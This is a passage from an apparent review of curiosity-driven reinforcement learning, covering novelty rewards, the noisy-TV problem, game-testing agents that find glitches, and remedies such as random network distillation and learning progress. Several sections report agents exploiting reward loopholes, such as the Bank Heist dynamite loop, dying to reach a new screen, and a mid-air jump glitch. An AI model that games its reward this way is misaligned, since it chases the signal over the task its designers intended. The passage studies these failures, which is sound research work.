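In symbols, with $z$ for the new screen and $z_1,\dots,z_N$ for the stored ones, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \max_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}(z, z_i) .$$

The reward depends only on the closest match. If the new screen has similarities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.98 to three stored screens, the agent earns 0.02. The software then stores the new screen unless it is practically identical to one already there.

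Each episode lasted at most 30 button presses. Ashok and colleagues emptied the store before each one to keep the reward the same across episodes, which makes training more stable. Each agent tended to settle on one route to a single high-reward change of screen, such as the entrance to a new map.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step around the starting area earns a reward of 0.02, while going through a door into a building earns 0.5. Going through the door then earns as much as 25 ordinary steps, almost a whole episode. Because the memory resets, the door earns 0.5 again in every later episode. An agent trained for 100,000 steps plays more than 3,300 episodes, so it could collect the reward for the same "new" room thousands of times, although a player would find the room new only once.

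This is close to a degenerate loop, completed by the restart at the end of each episode. The researchers made use of it by saving the screens from the first round of training and putting them in the store at the start of every episode in the second round. Agents in the second round then earned little reward for going through the first door and had to find something else. For the written guides, the researchers ran four rounds from each starting point.

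#### What the screen comparison missed

The reward also had the opposite weakness to Whidden's. A reward that could be too high for pacing characters in Pokémon Red would have been too low for the text that explains the game. Text takes up only a small part of a Game Boy screen, so a new line of dialogue in a familiar box looked almost the same as the previous line, even though a player might learn from it where to go next.

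Ashok and colleagues therefore added a second reward for text. Their software cuts each area of text into eight vertical strips and gives a reward equal to the fraction it has not stored before, so three new strips out of eight give 0.375. They trained some agents on screen novelty alone and others with the text reward making up 75 per cent of the total. The text reward requires people to mark where text appears in each game, and it attracts agents to menus as well as to dialogue.

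#### Useful discoveries and useless ones

Although the agents explored along narrow routes, they regularly found real features of the games. They placed bombs in Bomberman Quest, used particular attacks in Pokémon Red, and got different replies when they tried to interact with things in Survival Kids. The team's larger model had not learned, or could not consistently perform, some of these actions.

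Other discoveries were new but not very useful. The guide for The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening explains how to move the cursor to "Save & Quit" on the Game Over screen, which appears when the player's health reaches zero. The team built the guides only from moments with unusually high novelty rewards, so an agent had apparently earned a high reward by dying. Death in Link's Awakening leads to a screen that the agent may not have seen in that episode, whereas in the 54-environment study it sent agents straight back to a familiar opening.

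Ashok and colleagues describe the raw output as interesting moments mixed with noise, and they filtered it heavily. When the same screen appeared twice on the way to a high-reward moment, their software usually cut everything between the two appearances, which removed small loops. It then grouped the remaining clips by their final screens. The team used the larger model to identify the task the player had performed in each group, and discarded groups for which the model found no clear task.

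After that filter, the model named 2,367 different tasks across nine training games. It then looked at the clips for each task and tried to extract advice that would not be obvious to a new player. It succeeded with 1,201 clips, so at most about half of the tasks yielded any advice. In the role-playing game Runes of Virtue, at most a quarter did. These counts suggest that a large share of the most novel moments taught nothing useful, though they rely on one model's judgements of what is obvious and leave out the groups that the team had already discarded.

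The team gave the finished guides to an agent and tested it on 50 tasks per game. In Bomberman Pocket, its success rate rose from 72 to 88 per cent, a relative gain of 22 per cent, or eight more tasks. In another Zelda game it rose from 40 to 44 per cent. But success fell by 17 per cent in Pokémon Crystal, by 25 per cent in the detective game Deja Vu 2, and by 29 per cent in the first Deja Vu. The average over all ten games rose from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent.

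The largest losses look worse as percentages than as numbers of tasks. No model in the team's first tests completed more than 22 per cent of the tasks in Deja Vu, so a fall of 29 per cent there probably means about three fewer completed tasks out of 50 at most. The results don't show that useless discoveries caused the losses. The agent could have picked the wrong advice for a task, or the larger model could have misread a clip. A test of guides written from randomly chosen moments of play would show how much of the gain or loss came from searching for novelty.

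## How often curious agents find bugs when testers want them to

Software testing provides better evidence of how often curious agents run into glitches than published anecdotes, from which we can't estimate a rate. Some testers use novelty rewards to look for faults. They may also plant faults beforehand and count how many the agent finds, or repeat the search without the novelty reward and compare the results.

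### How the testing works

The tester rewards an agent for reaching parts of a game that it has rarely visited, and records where it goes. The tester then needs a way to tell which of the recorded paths reveal a fault, which software testers call an *oracle*. The oracle might be a person who watches replays, or a rule that flags any path that takes the player outside the walls.

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, points out that the search and the oracle need not be learned together. It describes Wuji, a 2019 system that combined evolutionary search with reinforcement learning and used four oracles based on 1,349 real bugs. In tests that included two commercial combat games, Wuji found three new bugs that the developers confirmed. Counts can be this small when nobody has planted the bugs. Wuji also pursued progress in the game, so the three bugs don't measure the effect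 of curiosity alone.

### Playtesting with 320 curious agents

*Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at the games company Electronic Arts. The team trained 320 agents with no task reward on a map 500 metres square and 50 metres high. The map had climbable walls, elevators and places a player could reach only through a series of jumps.

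Whenever an agent was more than 5 metres from every stored position, the software stored its position as a new point. Otherwise, it added a visit to the nearest stored point. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\left(1-\frac{N}{500}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to that point. The first visit pays almost 0.5, the 250th pays 0.25 and the 500th pays nothing. Each episode lasted up to a minute of game time, and new episodes tended to start from rarely visited points.

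After about 24 hours, the agents had covered 90 per cent of an estimated 25,000 reachable points. Agents that pressed buttons at random, with the same choice of starting points, reached only the easily accessible areas.

#### The faults they found

Gordillo and colleagues planted some faults. They removed the collision box, the invisible shape that makes an object solid, from one segment of a wall, and an agent left the map through that segment. They also added surfaces that froze the player, and the agents found all of those surfaces.

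At least three other faults were accidental. Agents got stuck in a gap between two platforms, and they climbed a sloping corner to a platform that they should have needed the elevator to reach. In an early version of the map, they got trapped between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky.

The designers supplied the rules for spotting these problems. They drew a boundary around the playable area, and the software saved the path of any agent that crossed it at a new place. They could also mark regions that players should not be able to enter. To find places where players might get stuck, the team looked for points where unusually many episodes ended. That last rule would also flag a pit intentionally built as a trap, so a person still has to check the result.

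The curious agents launched into the sky did encounter a physics fault, but it is unclear whether they sought it. At 50 steps per second, one trapped agent would use up all the reward at its position in ten seconds. The flight could have brought more reward, because it might have carried the agent past several unvisited points before it crossed the boundary and the episode ended. Gordillo and colleagues don't report the reward during the flight or whether agents learned to return to the gap, but their description makes the launch sound more like an accident.

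We also can't work out a bug rate from this study. The 320 agents ran for 24 hours each, or 7,680 agent-hours in total, but the accidental faults didn't all come from the same version of the map. The team also doesn't report how many faults were planted or how many the random agents found.

### More coverage, fewer recognised bugs

After a search like this, designers still have to work out which paths are suspicious. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) tried to automate more of that work in *CCPT* by combining curiosity with imitation of expert players. They built a map of similar size, planted bugs in it and chose four hard-to-reach goal areas. They recorded six demonstrations of the intended route to each goal.

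The agent's reward at each step was

$$R = \alpha\,r_c + (1-\alpha)\,r_i + r_e .$$

Here $r_c$ is a curiosity reward from random network distillation, $r_i$ is a reward for behaving like the expert, and $r_e$ is a task reward of 10 for every step spent in the goal area. For each episode, the software drew $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1 and gave the agent that value. The agent earned more by copying the expert when $\alpha$ was near 0 and more by exploring when it was near 1.

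After training, the software took the paths that had reached the goal with $\alpha$ of at least 0.5. It used the final version of the predictor to calculate the average curiosity reward along each path, and highlighted the paths whose average was above a threshold. The episodes with low $\alpha$ had trained the predictor on the expert's routes, so a high average suggested that the agent had reached the goal in some other way.

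Sestini and colleagues compared this method with three simpler ones:

| Reward | States covered (millions) | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT, with varying $\alpha$ | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Fixed equal mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

The purely curious agents covered 25 per cent more states than the CCPT agents but found three fewer bugs. They found about four bugs per million states covered, compared with almost seven for CCPT. Exploring close to the routes players are supposed to take was a better use of time, at least for these bugs.

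The difference in highlighted bugs is larger. Sestini and colleagues explain that without expert demonstrations, there is no way to tell a suspicious path from normal play. They don't explain how the curiosity-only method still highlighted three bugs. In CCPT, the curiosity reward helps identify faults only because people have already demonstrated normal play.

These numbers are small, and the test suits the method because the team planted bugs in its own map and counted those the agents found around four goals it had supplied demonstrations for. The team doesn't report how many bugs there were to find or how much the counts varied between runs. It acknowledges that CCPT can miss bugs far from the demonstrated routes.

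#### A glitch that the agent learned to use

One of the highlighted paths relied on a glitch that let the character keep jumping in mid-air and get over a wall. Sestini and colleagues say the agent had learned to exploit the glitch and was not just triggering it at random. The path must also have had a fairly high average curiosity reward, because the software highlights only paths that do.

That makes this case stronger evidence than Pong, but it doesn't show that curiosity caused the jumping. The goal gave a reward of 10 per step, and the discount factor was only 0.90, so a shortcut that saved ten steps would almost triple the value of the goal reward at the start of the route. The agent had a good reason to jump over the wall even without curiosity. A run with the same glitch but no goal reward would test whether curiosity alone leads to the jumping.

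### Crashes with and without curiosity

Fuzz testing runs a program on many altered inputs to make it fail. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied it to trained systems that drive cars, steer aircraft away from each other or control robots. The paper's program, CureFuzz, slightly changes a starting situation, such as the positions of cars on a road, and then lets the trained system act.

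CureFuzz measures novelty with random network distillation, averaged over each run. It is more likely to alter a situation if the situation was novel, the tested system did badly in it, or a small change had led to a very different ending. Each environment has a fixed rule for what counts as a crash, such as a car hitting a building or a walking robot falling over. These crashes are failures of the tested system rather than bugs in the simulator.

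He and colleagues searched for 12 hours at a time, with five repetitions, and then repeated the experiment without the curiosity component. They generally divided the range of each variable into 100 parts to form a grid, and treated crashes as distinct if they fell in different cells. For the walking robot, they counted different sequences of terrain instead.

| Tested system | Crashes with curiosity | Crashes without | Distinct with curiosity | Distinct without |
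|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car trained by reinforcement learning | 295 | 46.3 | 89.4 | 26.6 |
| Car trained by imitation | 181 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 23.8 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 268 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| Three cooperating agents | 85 | 28.8 | 85.3 | 28.8 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 658 | 367 | 658 | 367 |

Curiosity increased the number of crashes on every system, by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4. For the cars and aircraft, the number of distinct crashes rose less steeply than the total, so many of the extra crashes were variations on ones the search had already found.

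The gain from curiosity may partly reflect a weak starting point. Without curiosity, CureFuzz found fewer crashes than an older program called MDPFuzz on four of the five systems, including the aircraft system, where it found 46 to MDPFuzz's 183. On the system with three cooperating agents, another method called G-Model found 185 crashes, more than twice as many as the full version of CureFuzz. Most of G-Model's crashes involved agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out.

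#### A novelty measure that didn't help

MDPFuzz also favours novelty, but it measures novelty by estimating how likely a sequence of events is, given those it has already seen. Its creators reported that this guidance helped it find more faults. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rewrote the program and tested it on seven cases, including the original four. In most of them, the version without novelty guidance found more faults.

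They also found serious bugs in the original code. In the walking-robot test, for example, about a fifth of the supposed alterations changed nothing. CureFuzz reused that code to generate its own alterations, so the same bug may have wasted some of its testing time. The bug would probably have affected the runs with and without curiosity alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

The two results are compatible because the programs measure novelty differently and combine it with different information. But they show that rewarding novelty doesn't always find more faults. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) includes CureFuzz in a newer comparison and adds random testing as a baseline, to separate real improvements from what random exploration would find anyway.

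### Coverage as a substitute for bugs

Some studies of curious testers measure coverage and do not count bugs. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) used a pair of agents in a maze of doors and buttons, where one agent acted and the other passed on what it could see from elsewhere. On medium-sized levels, the pair covered over 70 per cent of the possible door and button states, while a single curious agent covered less than 60 per cent. On large levels, the highest coverage was about 55 per cent. The team did not try to detect erratic behaviour that might indicate a bug, leaving that to future work.

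Higher coverage helps because an agent has to enter a room to find its faults, but it can visit a room without triggering them. *CA2* (Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same game state can lead to different function calls, depending on the player's action. An agent might stand beside a chest many times and never run the code for opening it with a full bag. The team instead trained agents on recordings of human play to reach particular functions in the code, and identified 94 functions as possible targets in the survival game Crafter. Reaching a function shows only that its code ran, so testers still need another way to check whether it ran correctly.

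#### Six exploits in a hockey game

Electronic Arts has also tried rewarding novel strategies instead of novel places. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie in a pre-release version of NHL 26, an ice hockey game. Their agents earned a task reward for scoring, so they were not purely curious, but each new agent earned nothing for a goal if an earlier agent had already used the same type of shot within 2 metres of where the new agent took it.

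Twenty agents trained without this rule found only two ways to score. A series of ten agents trained with it found those two and eight more in about 14 hours. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

The software could not distinguish those exploits from skilful play that the designers wanted to allow, so people had to review the results. Fuchs and colleagues note that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them. Some of their agents unexpectedly learned to score without shooting, and the software at first missed these strategies because it logged a strategy only when the agent took a shot.

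### Agents that nobody trained as testers

The best-supported conclusion is that a suitable novelty reward can lead a search to more faulty states, but the reward doesn't identify them as faulty. A missing collision box and a secret passage can earn the same reward if they lead to equally unfamiliar places, and only someone who knows how the game should work can tell which is the bug.

These figures don't give the probability that a curious agent trained for some other purpose will find a glitch. Planting bugs makes them more common. Gordillo and colleagues also started episodes in rarely visited places, whereas an Atari agent normally has to reach such places by playing from the opening screen. But an agent that trains for much longer than a test lasts has more chances to find a bug.

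*Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) warns that curiosity-driven agents may not work as expected in buggy environments, and that bugs can break the learning process. A low bug count could therefore mean that an early bug stopped the agent from exploring further.

A tester also needs an agent to reach a fault only once, whereas exploiting a fault means returning to it repeatedly. In the playtesting study, the reward for any position ran out after 500 visits, so the agents had little reason to stay at a fault. An agent rewarded for prediction error could keep getting reward from a fault with random effects. The number of bugs found in testing is therefore weak evidence of how often such an agent would keep returning to one.

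## Methods that remove some exploits, and what each leaves open

Most remedies change the curiosity reward so that agents stop earning it from randomness. Policy-invariant bonuses still reward novelty, but the bonuses cancel out over an episode, so they can't change which way of doing a task is best. Every method leaves something for an agent to exploit, and tests with harder kinds of noise have weakened some early claims of immunity.

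### Leaving out what the agent cannot affect

Inverse-dynamics features keep only what helps a network infer the agent's last action. Jarrett and colleagues note that these features can filter out noise unrelated to the agent. Noise that the agent triggers still gets through.

The filter also applies only to the reward, so the network that chooses the agent's actions still receives the whole screen. This may be why constant noise in DeepMind Lab lowered the forward-prediction agent's score about as much as noise the agent controlled.

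Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured the remaining weakness in MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They divided the combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had a second control. Whenever it set this control above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of the car's position and speed.

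| Curiosity reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT (distance in steps from earlier states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty estimation | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (another within-episode novelty bonus) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
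| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The largest fall, 86 per cent, was with inverse-dynamics features. Attraction to noise may not account for all of it, because an agent that sets the extra control at random freezes the car about half the time. That lost time is unlikely to explain so large a fall, but it could account for much of the smaller ones.

#### A trap that nobody built

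*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural trap in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks, avoids the police and can drop dynamite. The banks move each time the car enters or leaves a maze.

An agent with inverse-dynamics features and no task reward kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite. Its forward model could not predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. The game score rose because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the car covered much less of the maze.

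The Atari console has no source of randomness, so the banks' positions presumably depend on something in memory that the screen doesn't show.

### Random network distillation and the television that never repeats

Burda and colleagues claim that random network distillation "obviates" randomness and model inadequacy as sources of prediction error. The claim holds for a television with ten channels, because the predictor learns all ten pictures and the agent then stops earning reward for changing the channel.

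The method still rewards an agent for watching a television that never shows the same picture twice. Every picture is a new input, so the predictor always has too little data on it, and the method is meant to reward errors caused by too little data.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues created such a television in MiniGrid, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next view with random numbers. A standard MiniGrid view has 147 numbers, so even if each of the 73 or so random ones could take only two values, there would be about 10²² different noise patterns. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the same work, reports that this noise trapped agents using random network distillation.

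Mavor-Parker and colleagues also tested Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders with an extra button that replaced the next screen with photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images. Random network distillation did better than methods that predict pixels when there was no button, but it was vulnerable when the button was added. They suggest that the method can escape a trap with few pictures but not one with many. The photographs must eventually become familiar, but an agent can waste much of its training before that happens.

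The maze experiments of Jarrett and colleagues help show where the original claim holds. Their agent saw only the 5-by-5 area around it and had to get past four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, random network distillation still led the agent through the whole maze. The blocks had only a limited number of possible positions, which the predictor could learn. The agent did worse when a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, and very badly when it could trigger the pixels itself by choosing to do nothing.

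Random network distillation protects an agent from random changes between familiar screens, such as a delayed step through a doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, but it is not reliable when the agent can produce an endless supply of unfamiliar screens.

### Paying only for places that take several steps to reach

Savinov and colleagues designed episodic curiosity to base its reward more on how long an observation takes to reach than on how different it looks. The next television channel is only one button press away, so it should earn the agent little reward however strange it looks.

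The method works as follows:

1. A network trains on pairs of observations from the agent's experience. It learns to output a number near 1 if the two are within $k$ steps of each other and near 0 if they are much further apart.
2. Each episode starts with an empty memory. At every step, the network compares the current observation with everything in memory.
3. The software takes the 90th percentile of these comparisons, $C$, as a measure of how easily the agent could have reached its current position from places it remembers.
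4. The agent earns a bonus of $\alpha(\beta - C)$, where $\alpha$ sets the scale. If the bonus is large enough, the software adds the observation to memory.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, an observation with $C = 0.1$ gets a bonus of 0.4, and one with $C = 0.9$ gets a bonus of −0.4. Savinov and colleagues recommend $\beta = 0.5$ for episodes of fixed length and prefer $\beta = 1$ for episodes that can end early. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus never goes negative, so it doesn't encourage the agent to end the episode early, but it could teach the agent to prolong it.

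In DeepMind Lab, this reward removed the agent's habit of firing at walls. In MuJoCo, a simulated ant learned to move around with this as its only reward, calculated from a first-person view.

Savinov and colleagues chose the 90th percentile over the maximum because a single faulty comparison could distort the maximum. This leaves a small loophole, because a place counts as familiar only when about a tenth of the memory is close to it. If the network's comparisons are accurate, the formula implies that an agent with 200 distant observations in memory could reach a new spot, stand still, and earn the bonus on a little over 20 successive steps before it ran out.

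A larger problem is that the memory starts each episode empty, so the agent can earn a bonus for reaching the same distant but useless place every time. A glitch that throws the agent across the map might also earn a large bonus, because the agent would land far from any place in its memory. After training on enough examples of this, the network could learn that the landing place is only a few steps away.

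Endless noise is a further difficulty, because the network has to recognise that an unfamiliar picture is close to the last one. Hou and colleagues tested a related method, EDT, which rewards distance in steps from the nearest remembered state. In their test, which used images of handwritten digits, a zero was always followed by the same zero, while a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. EDT kept giving more reward for the random digits. The test puts a method that measures distance in steps at a disadvantage, because every sequence is only one step long. But noise also reduced EDT's coverage by 35 per cent in MountainCar, where the agent does move through a sequence of states.

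### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber's 1991 learning-progress reward gives no reward for a coin toss once the model predicts it as well as possible, because updates no longer reduce the error. Burda and colleagues list a 2007 method by Oudeyer and colleagues that works on the same principle.

Hou and colleagues' version, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One predicts the next observation. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference between that expected error and the actual error now:

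$$r_t = g(o_t,a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t .$$

Here $g$ is the second network's estimate, and $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared error of the current prediction. The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so halving an error gives a reward of about 0.69 whether the error falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001.

In the handwritten-digit test, rewards for both fixed and random transitions fell to about zero after roughly 150 steps. Hou and colleagues also built a three-room maze with 2,176 states and trained agents in it without a task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed constantly changing static. In another, the agent's view was replaced with a random photograph when it stood idle.

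The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent in either case. Without noise, EDT visited the most, 1,276, while the learning-progress agent visited about 1,269, calculated from its reported average over the three versions. Static on a wall shouldn't help an agent explore, so the learning-progress agent's gain of about 165 states with the noisy wall suggests that chance has a large effect on these results. On average, it led the next-best method by only 95 states.

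The evidence that learning progress resists noise is stronger than the evidence that it explores better overall. In MountainCar, it lost the least coverage to noise, but without noise, four of the other six methods covered more than it did. With noise, it led ensemble disagreement by 6 percentage points, but its own results varied by more than twice that between runs.

#### How learning progress could still go wrong

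Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is at least proportional to information gain, a measure of how much the data changes the model's beliefs, and that it is zero when there is no gain. They say the reward rises and falls with information gain, but a lower bound alone doesn't establish that. The proof also assumes simple, independent Gaussian noise.

A deterministic glitch still earns reward while the model is learning it. The reward is the drop in the logarithm of the model's error, so it doesn't shrink just because the error has become small. If each update cuts the error by 2 per cent, each update earns about 0.02 for as long as the model keeps improving at that rate. If the model forgets an old scene, the agent could return to it and earn reward again while the model relearns it, though nobody has shown an agent doing this.

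Static earns zero reward on average, but individual rewards can be positive or negative because some frames are easier to predict than expected and others are harder. An implementation that replaced negative rewards with zero would remove the protection. For example, if the rewards were equally often +0.1 and −0.1, the agent would then earn an average of 0.05 per frame from watching static.

### Asking several models

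Ensemble disagreement, a method that Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed in 2019, trains several forward models on the same experience. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r_t = \mathrm{Var}_i\,[f_i(s_t,a_t)] ,$$

where $f_i$ is the prediction of model $i$. In an unexplored room, three models might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.06. After enough coin tosses, all three predict the average of 0.5. They are still wrong on every toss, but they no longer disagree, so the coin stops earning reward.

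Ensembles held up in the MiniGrid test where random network distillation failed, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues conclude from their work as a whole that ensembles don't reliably resist random observations. In MountainCar, noise cut the ensemble agent's coverage by a third, although the agent still ranked second.

Noise may still affect the models through their inputs. When static fills the whole view, the models have to predict what comes next from an image none of them has seen, and they may disagree. Static keeps producing new images, so the disagreement could continue.

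Ensembles also take more compute because each model must be trained separately. Jarrett and colleagues add that the models often converge on the same outputs too early. An agent would then stop seeking out places it had not yet learned to predict.

### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own method uses one network with two outputs. The first predicts the next observation, $\hat{\mu}$, and the second predicts how much the real observation will vary around it, $\hat{\Sigma}$. The reward is the squared error minus the total predicted variance:

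$$r_t = \lVert s_{t+1}-\hat{\mu}_{t+1}\rVert^2 - \eta\,\mathrm{Tr}(\hat{\Sigma}_{t+1}) .$$

For a fair coin with outcomes of 0 and 1, $\eta = 1$ gives a reward of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Training divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so the network could lower its loss by predicting enormous variance everywhere. To prevent this, the loss adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the predicted variance. If $E$ is the average squared error, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance is $E/\lambda$, so the estimate is correct when $\lambda = 1$.

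In MiniGrid, however, the network had tended not to predict any uncertainty, so the team set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which makes the ideal prediction ten times too large. They also set negative rewards to zero to guard against overestimates. In Mario and Space Invaders, they set $\eta$ to 2, which subtracts the predicted variance twice. A perfectly estimated coin toss would then give a reward of $-0.25$, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it.

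These settings worked in the team's own experiments. In MiniGrid, the noisy television barely affected how many states the agent visited. When Mario and Space Invaders included the picture button, the agent did far better than agents using random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features or plain pixel prediction. Without the button, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better than the new agent. The new agent predicted pixels, which was a weaker starting point.

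The team also applied the correction to inverse-dynamics features in Bank Heist. The car then visited more of the maze and scored fewer points. This is good evidence that the original agent had been earning curiosity reward from the moving banks and the dynamite. The original agent also had no task reward, and nobody wanted its behaviour, so the case meets the three-part test for a curiosity-driven exploit.

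The method depends on telling noise apart from ignorance, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees it can. The variance estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where an explorer most needs it. If the network overestimates the variance there, it treats errors that come from ignorance as noise, and the agent has no incentive to return and learn more. The agent is still drawn to noise if the estimate is too low.

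Learning the variance also takes time. In Hou and colleagues' test with digits, the rewards took about 400 steps to fall to zero, compared with 150 for learning progress, and the random digits earned more in the meantime. In MountainCar, the method covered only 33 per cent of the bins without noise and 13 per cent with it. These results come from the developers of a competing method and appear to depend heavily on the settings.

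### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Curiosity in Hindsight, a method from Jarrett and colleagues, gives the model a hint about the random part of an outcome before judging its prediction. Suppose an agent bets that a die will land on six and loses. It could not have known the roll in advance, but if it understands the game, it can explain the loss once it is told that the die showed another number.

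One network takes what happened as input and produces the hint, a list of numbers. A second network uses the previous state, the action and the hint to reconstruct the outcome. At the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge, an ideal hint would record whether the emulator had repeated the previous action. The second network could then reconstruct the room on the screen, and the agent would earn no curiosity reward for crossing.

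A hint that contained the whole next screen would make every reconstruction perfect and remove all curiosity. Jarrett and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for hints that depend on the previous state and action. Most of the next screen does depend on them, so the hint should contain only what chance determined. The curiosity reward is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and this penalty.

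The team added the method to the forward-prediction agent of Guo and colleagues, whose strong Atari results came from games without sticky actions. In the maze with blocks, the original agent found the action that produced random pixels and kept choosing it. With the hindsight method added, the agent explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, the original agent stopped finding new rooms almost immediately, while the modified agent found most of the rooms.

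These experiments used three runs each. A broader test on ten Atari games used only one run per game, and hindsight improved the score in most games.

#### Two opposite results in Bank Heist

Jarrett and colleagues also tested the agents on Bank Heist, using the game score to measure exploration. The original agent scored poorly, and the one with hindsight scored much higher. The researchers took this as evidence that hindsight had freed the agent from the trap.

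Mavor-Parker and colleagues had found the opposite relationship. Their trapped agent scored well because the banks kept reappearing on top of the car, and the agent that explored more of the maze scored worse. The two studies used different agents, so both results could be right. But only a measure of where the car went could show whether the hindsight agent's high score in Bank Heist came from exploring the maze or from the same trap.

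In theory, the hindsight reward disappears once the networks have learned everything they can, provided they can represent the right answer. Until then, an agent can still earn reward from a learnable glitch, as it can with ordinary curiosity. It is unclear whether hindsight or learning progress handles noise better, because hindsight was not among the six methods that Hou and colleagues compared with their own. They still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

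### Making sure the bonus cannot change the task

Noise is only one way for a bonus to distract an agent. A policy-invariant bonus is meant to rule out distraction of any kind, by making sure that the best policy for the task remains the best after the bonus is added. The classic construction gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves to a new state $s'$:

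$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .$$

Suppose one room has a potential of 0, the next has a potential of 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Entering the second room gives a reward of 9.9, and going back gives −10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9.9, and the round trip adds up to zero. Over a whole episode, all the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does in between.

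Most curiosity rewards don't fit this formula, because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state. Forbes and colleagues have developed three methods to preserve the best policy with such rewards: Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) and Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping.

#### The MiniGrid study

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether GRM changes how agents behave in practice. They chose mostly small MiniGrid maps that an agent can learn without a bonus, so they could compare against ordinary behaviour. They trained agents with each of three bonuses, with and without GRM, and ran every combination ten times.

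One bonus was based on how often the agent had visited each state, and another was the forward-prediction reward with inverse-dynamics features. The third, maximum entropy, rewarded the agent for choosing its actions more randomly.

The team compared how often each trained agent visited each square with how often an agent trained without a bonus did. They added up the absolute differences and divided by the number of steps. This policy divergence is 0 if both agents divide their time among the squares in the same proportions and 2 if they never visit the same square. A value of 0.40 means that the agent would have to spend a fifth of its time in different squares to match the comparison agent.

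In the table, the first number in each cell is the divergence without GRM and the second is the divergence with it.

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State counting | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Forward prediction | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

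GRM reduced the divergence in five of the twelve comparisons and increased it in seven. The average hardly changed, from 0.59 to 0.60. The largest improvement was with maximum entropy in RedBlueDoors, where an agent has to open a red door and then a blue one. Without GRM, the agent learned to ignore the blue door.

These results don't contradict the theory. GRM leaves the set of best policies unchanged, and that set may contain several. In Empty, a room with nothing but a goal in the far corner, any reasonably direct route earns a good reward, so two agents can behave very differently and both do well. The comparison agent, trained without a bonus, was also imperfect, since its training failed in two of ten runs in both DoorKey and RedBlueDoors. Agents with a bonus sometimes behaved differently from it because they had learned something better.

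The divergence figures also lack a comparison between separately trained agents without a bonus, which would show how much of the difference is due to chance. For state counting, the versions with GRM used a bonus weight 20 times smaller in FourRooms and 10 times smaller in RedBlueDoors, so those comparisons changed both the method and the bonus weight.

Training time may matter most, because a guarantee about the best policy need not hold for the policy an agent has after limited training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that the guarantee did not prevent agents from deviating in shorter runs. Their paper gives the training length as 20.48 million, 10 million and 2 million frames in different places, while its listed settings multiply to about 2.05 million.

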